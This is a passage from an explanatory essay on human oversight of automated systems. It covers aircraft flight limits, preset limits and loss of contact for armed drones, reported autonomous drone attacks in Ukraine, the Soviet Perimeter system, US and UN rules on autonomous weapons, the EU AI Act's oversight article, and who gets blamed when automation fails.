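Flight computers can also stop pilots from making dangerous manoeuvres. On Airbus airliners since the A320 of 1988, the computers normally enforce hard limits. A pilot who pulls the stick fully back gets only the steepest angle or tightest pull-up that the computers allow. Boeing's 777 and 787 have soft limits. The controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, but a pilot who uses enough force can go past it. On the 777, resistance to a steeper turn begins at about 35 degrees of bank.

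Hard limits let a pilot react to sudden danger without worrying about stalling. In 2009, an A320 landed on the Hudson River after birds disabled both engines. Investigators found that the captain could pull the stick fully back without risking a stall, but that the computers had weakened the effect of his final pull, so the nose rose less than he wanted just before the aircraft hit the water.

The usual argument for soft limits is that a pilot may need to damage an aircraft to save it. In 1985, the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 recovered from a dive over the Pacific by pulling about 5g, twice the aircraft's design limit, and everyone survived. A hard limit at 2.5g might have made that recovery impossible. But the 747 had no electronic limits of either kind. Limits on its angle and speed might have prevented the dive.

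A false sensor reading can cause a hard limit to override the pilot wrongly. In 2008, a faulty air-data unit on a Qantas A330 sent the flight computers false readings that showed the nose too high. The computers pitched the aircraft down twice, injuring more than 100 people. In 2014, two of the three angle sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze at the same reading, and the computers used them instead of the third, which was correct. The aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet a minute. After consulting technicians on the ground, the crew removed the limit by switching off part of the air-data system, which shows that pilots can override Airbus's limits if they know how.

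The evidence doesn't show which kind of limit is safer. Airbus's accident statistics support having electronic limits, since airliners with them have had far fewer loss-of-control crashes per flight than the previous generation. But the statistics group Airbus aircraft with the 777 and 787, so they don't compare the two kinds. Comparing individual models wouldn't help much, because fatal crashes are so rare that one or two can change the ranking, and the aircraft also differ in age, routes and crew training.

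A pilot also has to be strong enough to overcome a soft limit. The 737 MAX didn't have the 777's system, but its pilots could resist MCAS by pulling on the column. The Ethiopian crew pulled with up to 110 pounds of force and still couldn't raise the nose.

### When to make a veto easy

The earlier model can show whether a veto does more good than harm. As before, p is the chance that the threat is real, F the harm from acting without a threat and M the harm from failing to act against a real one. Let h be the chance that a person stops a wrong action and e the chance that the person stops a right one. Then, for each alarm:

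benefit of a veto = (1 − p) × h × F − p × e × M

Suppose acting on a false alarm causes 20 units of harm (F), and failing to act on a real one causes 100 (M). A person with a veto stops half of the wrong actions and a tenth of the right ones. If 10% of alarms are real, the veto prevents 9 units of harm per alarm, on average, and causes 1. If 90% are real, it prevents 1 and causes 9. The veto reduces harm only in the first case, although the person is equally skilled in both.

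A veto should be easy when a wrong action by the machine would do great harm and losing the function would do little. MCAS was such a function. It improved handling in unusual conditions, but the aircraft could still fly and land without it. Pilots should therefore have had one obvious control that turned MCAS off for the rest of the flight and left their thumb switches for electric trim working.

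Vetoing the machine should require a deliberate step when stopping it could be disastrous but is sometimes necessary, and when there is time to check. Emergency reactor cooling is an example. Requiring a second person's agreement may also help if that person examines different evidence, such as coolant temperature and pressure instead of the pressurizer level. Both safeguards use up some of the time available for a veto, so neither suits a decision that has to be made in seconds.

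Designers or regulators should consider withholding a veto when people have too little time to judge, know no more than the machine and would do great harm by stopping a correct action. The first half hour of a reactor fault meets these conditions. TCAS meets them too, and a veto in one cockpit can also defeat a correct response in the other. Regulators withhold that veto only through a rule that pilots must follow TCAS orders unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

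The strongest objection to withholding a veto is that designers must then foresee every way the machine could go wrong. Boeing's engineers misjudged both the fault and the pilots' response to it. If they had also removed the cutout switches, the Lion Air crew who landed safely would have had no reliable way to stop MCAS. A design fault can also recur in every aircraft of the same type, but a person may notice what the designers missed.

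Accident records undercount successful overrides, just as they undercount shots that operators rightly decline. After the safe Lion Air landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude warnings, and the aircraft took off with the same fault the next day.

This objection is weaker when a wrong automatic action does little harm. Unneeded emergency cooling is usually tolerable for half an hour, so a regulator can reasonably prevent operators from stopping it. If an aircraft's automation wrongly pushes the nose down near the ground, the crew may have only seconds to respond, so they need an override even if other crews will sometimes use it by mistake.

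## Limits set in advance and loss of contact

An override is useless if nobody can communicate with the machine. When a missile has no data link, or a drone has flown into jamming, the only control left is preset limits, which are bounds on what a machine may do that people set before it runs.

### What people can limit

Suppose an army sends a small armed drone to look for an enemy radar. Its crew can limit the area it searches (a 5 km by 5 km square), how long it searches (20 minutes), what it may attack (one model of radar, recognised by its signal) and how many attacks it may make (one, because attacking destroys the drone). They can also set conditions that end the mission early, such as a low battery or a poor estimate of the drone's position.

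Limits on area and target type make a wrong attack less likely, and a limit on the number of attacks caps the damage if all other safeguards fail. Ten single-use drones can carry out at most ten wrong attacks, while a gun with a faulty classifier can keep firing until it runs out of ammunition.

A limit works only if the machine can detect when it has reached it. A time limit needs only an onboard clock, which an enemy can't jam. An area limit is harder to enforce because the machine has to track its position. If a drone loses satellite navigation and estimates its position from its speed and heading with an error of 2% of the distance flown, it will be about 100 metres off after 5 km and 1 km off after 50 km. An enemy who jams the control link often jams satellite navigation too, so a drone can lose contact with its supervisor at the same time as it loses track of its boundary.

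Time limits on unattended weapons are more than a century old. A Hague convention of 1907 banned drifting contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after their users lost control of them. Under rules from 1996, at least 90% of the anti-personnel mines that an army scatters by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

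*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), groups controls by what they act on. Controls on the weapon restrict its targets, area, duration and effects. Controls on the environment keep civilians away from the weapon, for example through exclusion zones and warnings, or limit its use to places without civilians. Controls on human-machine interaction let people supervise the weapon and intervene. One kind of control can partly make up for another, so a weapon used far out at sea can use cruder target recognition than one used in a town. If the weapon has no communication link, nobody can intervene after launch, so the controls on the weapon and its environment must be stricter.

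The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time frame, an area and other constraints that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. If the link is broken, nobody can provide that input, so the weapon must end the engagement. But the directive doesn't require constant contact, and a weapon that is still within its limits may continue without it.

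Engineers set similar limits for automated vehicles. A vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its makers designed it to drive itself, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. The original UN rules for automated lane keeping allowed the system only on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The car hands control to its driver or stops when it reaches the edge of its domain, much as the directive requires of a weapon.

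A car can check many of its limits with a map, a speedometer and a rain sensor. A weapon's most important limit may be that no civilians are nearby, which is much harder to detect. An enemy also has strong reason to disguise targets, while other road users rarely try to deceive a car's sensors.

### What a machine does without its operator

Designers have to choose a fallback state for a machine that loses its link. For an armed drone there are five main options.

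| What the drone does | The last decision a person made about a target | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Returns to base | None needed | It may not find its way, or may lead the enemy to its crew |
| Circles and waits for the link | None needed | It runs out of fuel or battery |
| Lands | None needed | It lands somewhere dangerous, or the enemy captures it |
| Continues to an approved target | Chose that target | Nobody can cancel the attack if the scene changes |
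| Chooses a target itself | Set an area and the types of target | It attacks the wrong object within those limits |

The first three options avoid an attack, but they can still go wrong. In September 2009 the US Air Force shot down one of its own Reaper drones over Afghanistan after the crew lost control and it kept flying towards the border. Stopping can also be unsafe on the ground. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over, as its software was designed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

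The 2012 edition of the Pentagon directive allowed a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle to attack a target after communications failed if an authorised operator had already selected that target, but the weapon could not select a new one.

Jamming makes that line hard to keep because radio signals in open air weaken with the square of distance. Suppose a drone flies from its operator towards a vehicle 10 km away that carries a jammer as powerful as the operator's transmitter. One kilometre into the flight, the operator's signal is 81 times as strong as the jammer's, and the ratio is reversed 1 km from the vehicle. The drone is therefore most likely to lose contact near the target, when the operator needs a clear picture to decide what to attack.

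If the operator can pick out the vehicle before the link breaks, software can lock on to it and steer the drone the rest of the way. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that until now machine vision has been used at scale in the war in Ukraine only for this final stage. A stronger jammer forces the operator to choose the target from farther away, where a military truck may look the same as a civilian one. If the drone responds to a lost link by returning, waiting or landing, the jammer has worked, so an army that wants the attack to succeed despite jamming has a strong incentive to let the drone choose the target.

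Removing the radio link also makes a drone harder to detect. According to Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice*, a Russian drone without one evades most Ukrainian detectors, which pick up control signals. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) describes the Bumblebee, a drone that a Ukrainian brigade uses with or without a pilot, including under jamming.

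A drone can resist jamming without choosing its own targets. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes how Russia's V2U drone finds its way by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. This method replaces satellite navigation but does not choose the target. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre back to the operator. The fibre limits range and can snag or break, but nobody can jam it, so the operator can keep choosing the target until impact.

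### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026, New Scientist reported that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers for the first time. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, who spoke at a press event organised by the Ukrainian embassy. He described a single test two years earlier, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine.

Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian account of the New Scientist report, describes how ten quadcopters flew 3 to 5 km in about ten minutes, then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator" mode. In this mode, they searched a set stretch of the front and attacked whatever their software recognised. The operators had no video and couldn't intervene. Piloted drones later inspected the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Kokhanovskyy, quoted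 in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

The evidence that these drones killed anyone is weak. Nobody recorded the attacks, and HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* reports that Kokhanovskyy, who supplied the technology, didn't oversee the test. Artillery and piloted drones were also killing soldiers on that front, so bodies found afterwards don't show which weapon killed them. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test.

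Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in making his technology sound effective, but what he described conflicts with his government's stated policy, so he is less likely to have been merely advertising. Ukraine's defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, and he said this ban was why the drones had not gone into wider use. He also said officials were discussing with companies whether to relax it. An officer from a drone regiment that took no part in the test told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator in control.

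If the account is right, people limited the area and the number of drones, and the batteries limited the duration. The limit on target type was very loose. Kokhanovskyy said that "everything it sees will be killed", although the drones could attack only what their software had learned to recognise. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) notes that such a mission needs careful planning, because the drones might attack civilians or their own side. The safety of the test depended almost entirely on nobody else being in the area.

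A commander could have stopped the test by not launching the drones. It is less clear whether anyone could have stopped them during the ten-minute flight to the front. Small Wars Journal describes them as cutting their communications link, which implies that they had one at first, while Kokhanovskyy said there was "no connection to the drone at all". In both accounts, nobody could stop the drones once they began searching.

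An earlier but weaker candidate for the first such killing comes from Libya. A UN panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made drones there had been set to attack without a data link to an operator. Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021) notes that the panel's report did not make clear whether these drones had killed anyone.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

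On 6 July 2026 a small fixed-wing Russian drone, a Molniya, flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It hit a nearby wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported on 24 August that people had sent the drone to the station but that its software had selected the target there, probably the propane tanks.

The case for this rests on findings by Ukrainian officers and specialists. The drone was one of about six flying together, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for receiving an operator's commands. They contained Jetson Orin modules, small computers that the American company Nvidia sells for robotics and similar uses. The specialists say the drone's unencrypted data included pictures of the terrain and code for the types of object it should attack.

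Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* explains that a missing antenna doesn't prove that a drone chose its target, since it could have been following a programmed route to fixed coordinates. A computer that can recognise objects doesn't prove it either. The code is the best evidence, but the public has only the Ukrainian specialists' description of it.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that investigators recovered modules from this attack and from intact drones. The journalists saw two drones that had failed to explode in other attacks, and Meduza points out that the wreckage of the fatal one doesn't appear in the newspaper's article. Mediafax describes another Molniya without an antenna, which carried a different computer, so Russia may be testing more than one version. Outlook India (2026)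 reports that Russia has not publicly confirmed autonomous targeting.

Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS said that, if the findings are confirmed, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. She has cautioned that the technology isn't fully autonomous at every stage of an operation, according to Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, described the weapon as a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track particular objects.

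It is unclear whether this drone was an autonomous weapon by the American definition. If the operators selected the petrol station as the target and the software only chose where to hit it, one could call the drone semi-autonomous, like a homing missile that picks its aim point on a ship. If they gave it a general area and told it to find propane tanks, it was autonomous. The answer depends partly on what the drone would have done if it had missed the station, which is not publicly known. The Bakhmut drones are a clearer case, because by Kokhanovskyy's account nobody had selected a particular target.

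The software's choice of target may also not have caused the deaths. The drone was heading for the station when it failed to clear a building, and a drone following fixed coordinates could have hit the same building. A pilot watching the video might have avoided it or noticed the people beside it, though a pilot under orders to destroy a petrol station in a city might have attacked anyway. People had already made the decision that put civilians at greatest risk, which was to attack the station.

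According to the published evidence, the limits set before launch were the drone's destination and the types of object it could attack. Nobody on the Russian side could have stopped it after launch, because it could not receive orders. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators chose a category of target rather than a particular victim.

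The drones had no link for Zaporizhzhia's defenders to jam. The defenders have hung roughly 240 miles (390 km) of netting against drones and set plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. The sheets interfere with the limit on target type. If they work, the drone may fail to recognize the tank or mistake something else for one.

### Where the limits fail

How well a limit on target type works depends on how clearly the targets differ from everything else in the area. For example, software might recognise 95% of military trucks but also mistake 5% of civilian trucks for military ones.

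| Trucks in the area | Military trucks attacked | Civilian trucks attacked | Share of attacks that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95 military, 5 civilian | 90.25 | 0.25 | 0.3% |
| 50 military, 50 civilian | 47.5 | 2.5 | 5% |
| 5 military, 95 civilian | 4.75 | 4.75 | 50% |

The software is identical in every row, so a test result of "95% accurate" means little until someone specifies where the army will use the weapon. If a commander defines that area badly, an otherwise acceptable weapon can be wrong half the time.

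Some target categories permit unlawful attacks even with perfect recognition. A propane tank looks the same whether it supplies an army or a block of flats. A soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded still looks like a soldier to software that recognises uniforms, but the law forbids attacking him. A drone could attack that soldier, or a tank that supplies only flats, and stay within its limits, because the limits describe appearance while the law depends on how an object is used or what a person is doing.

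A scene can also change after the last person looks at it. If groups of civilians enter a search area at random times, once an hour on average, the chance that at least one arrives is 15% during a ten-minute mission, 63% in an hour and 95% in three hours. Ten minutes of reconnaissance before launch is therefore much more useful for a short mission than for a long one.

Limits set in advance matter most for loitering weapons, which circle over an area until they find a target and then dive into it. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz singled out Israel's Harpy as a rare example of a weapon in service that could search a wide area and attack targets nobody had individually selected. Its target type is unusually narrow because it homes in on radar signals, and few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar. But the signal doesn't show who is near the radar or whether the enemy has parked it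 next to a hospital.

Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that a drone can reassess the scene just before impact, whereas an artillery shell can't change course. This comparison is fair if the army would otherwise have fired a shell at the same place. The drone's advantage also depends on what it checks. Confirming that the object is still a truck would not protect a family that has just walked up to it, so the designer would need to add another condition, such as aborting the attack if the camera detects people nearby. That condition would not protect people hidden behind a wall, and in Zaporizhzhia the danger extended well beyond the object the drone was looking for.

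Limits set in advance also depend on the assumption that the machine will behave as it did in testing. Homeland Security Newswire published a warning that this assumption would fail for weapons that keep learning after deployment, because an enemy could feed them misleading data. The Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia drones are not known to have kept learning after deployment.

### Nuclear launch

Most machines are designed to do less when they lose contact, but the Soviet system Perimeter, which entered service in 1985, was designed to move closer to a nuclear launch. Soviet leaders feared that an American strike might kill them before they could order retaliation.

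The most detailed accounts of the Soviet Perimeter system come from Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on nuclear command systems, and from the journalist David Hoffman, in *The Dead Hand* (2009). In a crisis, the leadership would activate the system. It would then monitor measurements such as ground tremors, light and radiation for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and check whether the military's high command was still in contact. If there had been explosions and contact with the high command had been lost, authority to launch would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the nuclear missiles below.

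On this account, Perimeter kept people in the loop, since nothing would launch unless the crew acted. Hoffman reports that Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Other accounts, some of them in the Russian press, describe a mode that needs no crew, and outsiders can't tell which accounts are right. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on duty, but Russia has published little about how it works now.

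It is also uncertain how much of a check the crew would have been. They would have relied on the system's sensors and couldn't have asked their superiors, whose silence was one of the conditions for launch. Petrov, by contrast, could report his doubts to someone. A crew trained to launch when the conditions were met might have simply followed the procedure.

In the earlier model, the case for launching by default is very weak once an attack has happened. Retaliation would save few of the people already under attack, so M, the harm from failing to act, is small, while F, the harm from launching by mistake, could be hundreds of millions of deaths. The argument for systems like Perimeter is that an enemy who expects certain retaliation may not attack. The Soviet Union weakened this deterrent by keeping Perimeter secret. Yarynich argued instead that leaders could wait when a warning was doubtful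 if they knew retaliation would follow even if they were killed. Even a secret system can provide this benefit, as long as the leaders trust it.

Britain prepares for the same loss of contact without such machinery. Each of its missile submarines carries a sealed, handwritten letter from the prime minister, telling the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The instructions are set in advance, but a person has to read them and carry them out.

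The United States committed in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In 2024, President Biden and China's President Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both are political commitments that a later president can abandon.

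Congress stated as policy in the defence authorisation act for 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. The statement stays in law unless Congress changes it, but it is narrower than the 2022 wording, which also covers the information that reaches the president. The commitment to keep someone in Petrov's position, judging whether a warning is real, therefore depends mainly on a policy that the White House can rewrite.

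## What the rules require of the supervisor, and who answers for failure

American policy doesn't require a person in the loop for non-nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgment before launch, by choosing the weapon, the area and the time, so a weapon can comply even if nobody approves its individual attacks.

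The directive doesn't guarantee a veto over each attack either. Supervised weapons, which an operator can stop, are only one subtype of the autonomous weapons it permits. Operators must have clear procedures for switching a weapon's functions on and off, and a weapon that uses AI must follow a Pentagon principle that people can deactivate a system if it behaves in unintended ways. But people might deactivate it only after the first wrong attack. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article on the US position from West Point's Lieber Institute, describes the standard as requiring that people can override a weapon when necessary, which is stricter than the directive's text.

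### How a weapon gets approved

An autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development begins and again before it enters service. Two of them, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, are the same both times. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before entry into service.

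At the first stage, the officials mostly check designs and plans. They must verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment, keeps the weapon to its intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. At the second stage, they need evidence from realistic tests, including tests against an enemy who interferes with the weapon. They must also verify that operators can readily understand its displays and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

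Four groups of weapons skip this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed sites or crewed platforms against time-critical or saturation attacks, and that select only materiel (equipment) as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some kinds of jamming

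A few hypothetical weapons show where the line falls.

| New weapon | Senior review? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Homing missile fired at a ship the operator chose | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Automatic gun that defends its own crewed ship from missiles, with an operator who can stop it | No | Supervised local defence |
| The same gun with nobody able to stop it | Yes | No supervision |
| Supervised gun that shoots at people approaching a base | Yes | People aren't materiel |
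| Drone that searches an area for radars and attacks them | Yes | Chooses its own targets, and isn't defending anything |

The exemption for crewed ships and staffed bases fits the earlier model, because a missile that gets through could kill many people and there may be no time to ask for approval. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is harder to justify, because a missile that gets through may destroy only a machine, and the directive doesn't limit this exemption to time-critical or saturation attacks.

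In ordinary military usage, "materiel" includes even crewed aircraft, so a supervised battery that defends an airbase by firing automatically at aircraft and missiles would seem to qualify. Patriot is that kind of weapon, and it killed three allied airmen in 2003.

An exempt weapon still needs testing, a legal review and a written record of why it is exempt. An approved weapon needs a new review if its software, mission, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change enough that the old approval no longer covers it. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The directive doesn't apply to autonomous cyberspace capabilities, such as software that attacks or defends computer networks.

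The update that the White House has ordered could change any of these rules.

### The UN talks

At UN talks in Geneva in March 2026, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute. It argued that the law of war already requires human judgment when attackers distinguish civilians from combatants, weigh the harm to civilians and take precautions. It also warned that a fixed standard would hold back American forces against enemies who don't observe one, and said that commanders, operators and designers remain accountable in any case. On this view, a system defending against a drone attack in progress may need less human input than a loitering weapon over a city.

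The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one country can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of governmental experts to draft elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, records the group's chair presenting the result at a preparatory meeting the following week. The elements define these weapons, confirm that the law of war applies to them, require control and human judgment, and set out measures on risk and accountability.

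The definition depends on what a weapon can do. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair recorded on the expert group's last day that a system's design purpose doesn't matter. A Phalanx gun would therefore seem to count even on a ship that always keeps it in manual mode. The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets that the attackers have identified, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the system chooses. Only the first takes a weapon outside the definition, much as in the American directive.

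The wording on control changed considerably before everyone accepted it. The group's draft of the previous December, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". On 1 September, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft still listed four components:

- a responsible chain of command that can assess whether the weapon's use is lawful and ethical
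- restrictions on scale, target type, time, space and number of engagements
- assurance that only a human can change the target and mission parameters
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgment and control in practice. France said the report lacked limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, which suggests that at least the third component was cut or changed.

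Human Rights Watch had also asked the group to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". After the report's adoption, the American delegate praised its paragraphs on "control and human judgment", a phrase in which "human" describes only the judgment. This reading may explain why the United States accepted in September something close to what it had refused in March. Italy's delegate said people could exercise control "directly or indirectly", and Türkiye said for the record that the text doesn't require constant direct human control. On these readings, limits set before launch could be enough, and nobody would need to be able to stop an individual attack.

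### A mandate to develop, not negotiate

The treaty's review conference ran from 16 November 2026 until early on 21 November. Beforehand, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach.

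Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to its president, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts have until 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should bind the countries that join it.

Al-Monitor (2026) reports that Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions and that these weapons could reduce harm. It considers human control important for obeying the law but wants each country to decide how to exercise that control. The American delegation said the experts needed more time to work out how existing law applies and suggested a mandate of several years.

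Austria fears that without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way and so weaken it. Brazil's ambassador complained that the technology is moving faster than diplomacy.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty because the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to predict and limit, which makes it harder to protect civilians, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The treaty would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly. The ICRC's working paper (2026) also proposes letting the rest target only objects that are military "by nature". A tank or an air-defence radar would qualify, but a petrol station like the one in Zaporizhzhia would not, even if an army used it.

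The Stop Killer Robots campaign wants to ban weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control. It argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that nobody can be properly accountable for a weapon without meaningful control over it.

After the conference, the ICRC urged countries to act on a call for negotiations that 163 states had backed in a UN General Assembly committee in October, according to A News. The convention works by consensus, so those states can't impose a treaty under it. They could negotiate one elsewhere, but South Africa and South Korea warned in September against splitting the work between forums. A treaty without the main military powers would also not bind the countries most likely to use these weapons.

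### What makes control meaningful

The British organisation Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It argued that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, isn't in meaningful control. It later said such control requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, time for human judgment and intervention, and someone who is accountable for the result.

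In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises their moral responsibility for its effects.

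Suppose an airliner flies towards the imaginary air-defence battery, giving the crew an overwhelming reason not to fire. If the battery can't distinguish the airliner from a missile, it fails the tracking condition. Requiring an operator's approval doesn't help if the operator sees only the computer's mistaken symbol. If nobody in the crew, the command or the design team understands how often the computer makes this mistake, the battery fails the tracing condition too.

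A reactor's automatic shutdown system, by contrast, can meet both conditions with no operator involved in the decision, because it trips for the reasons its engineers intended, and they understand and accept responsibility for it. Meaningful human control in this sense is therefore different from having a human in or on the loop.

The drones in the reported Bakhmut test probably failed the tracking condition, since their software wouldn't have held fire for a surrendering soldier. The tracing condition is harder to judge, because whoever launched the drones may have fully understood that they would attack anything they recognised.

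Critics usually say that "meaningful" is too vague to test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions don't specify how many relevant reasons a system must respond to, or how well a person must understand it, so two governments could apply them to the same weapon and reach opposite conclusions. The objection is fair, but the American standard of "appropriate" judgment has the same problem. In practice, Pentagon officials decide what counts as appropriate. A binding treaty could oblige a government to defend its interpretation to other countries, although a vague treaty would give them little to enforce. Limits on time, area, target type and number of attacks are much easier to check than whether control is "meaningful" or judgment is "appropriate".

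### Europe's rules for civilian AI

The European Union's AI Act (2024) describes in more detail what a supervisor needs. Article 14 applies to high-risk AI, which includes many systems used in hiring, education, policing, border control and critical infrastructure. The company that supplies such a system must design it so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

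- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar control that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Most of Article 14 is compatible with either default. A hiring system could reject applicants unless a manager intervenes, or wait for the manager to approve each rejection. The article does require approval for remote biometric identification, for example when software matches a face on a camera to a name in a database. Nobody may act on such a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could do the most harm, if lawmakers consider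 the rule disproportionate.

In the earlier experiments, training about automation bias helped only partly, and adding a second person who saw the same automated aid didn't help. So the word "separately" matters in the two-person rule, though two people who separately check the same blurred image may still make the same mistake.

Article 14 also accounts for supervisors who may be inattentive or poorly trained, by putting the first duty on the supplier. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer would breach that requirement if it assigned oversight to an untrained clerk who wasn't permitted to press the stop button.

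None of this applies to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Cars and aircraft also mostly follow their own safety laws. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, and from August 2027 for AI built into certain regulated products. A law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Until those dates, suppliers of high-risk systems don't have to comply with Article 14, which describes what a supervisor ought to have.

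### Where the blame falls

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that human operators can become "moral crumple zones" for the machines they supervise, taking the blame for failures they had little real control over. Like a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, they protect the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is Three Mile Island, where the operators took much of the blame although their instruments had misled them.

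After the Uber death in Tempe, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber in March 2019. In 2020 a grand jury charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The criminal charges fit Elish's description. Only the driver was charged, although the NTSB had also faulted Uber, which had removed the second employee from the car and switched off Volvo's emergency braking. Uber reached a private settlement with members of the victim's family.

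The phrase "little real control" fits the driver less well, because she could have stopped the car if she had been watching the road instead of her phone. She had little influence over the conditions that made inattention likely, but she had a good deal over whether she looked at the screen. An attentive sailor blamed for failing to stop an automatic gun in 2.7 seconds would be a clearer example of a moral crumple zone.

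With weapons, there is also a risk that nobody is held responsible. War crimes prosecutors generally have to prove intent or knowledge, so a commander who launches an autonomous weapon in good faith may commit no crime if it unexpectedly attacks civilians, and the weapon itself cannot be tried. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, cites the erosion of accountability as one reason for a treaty.

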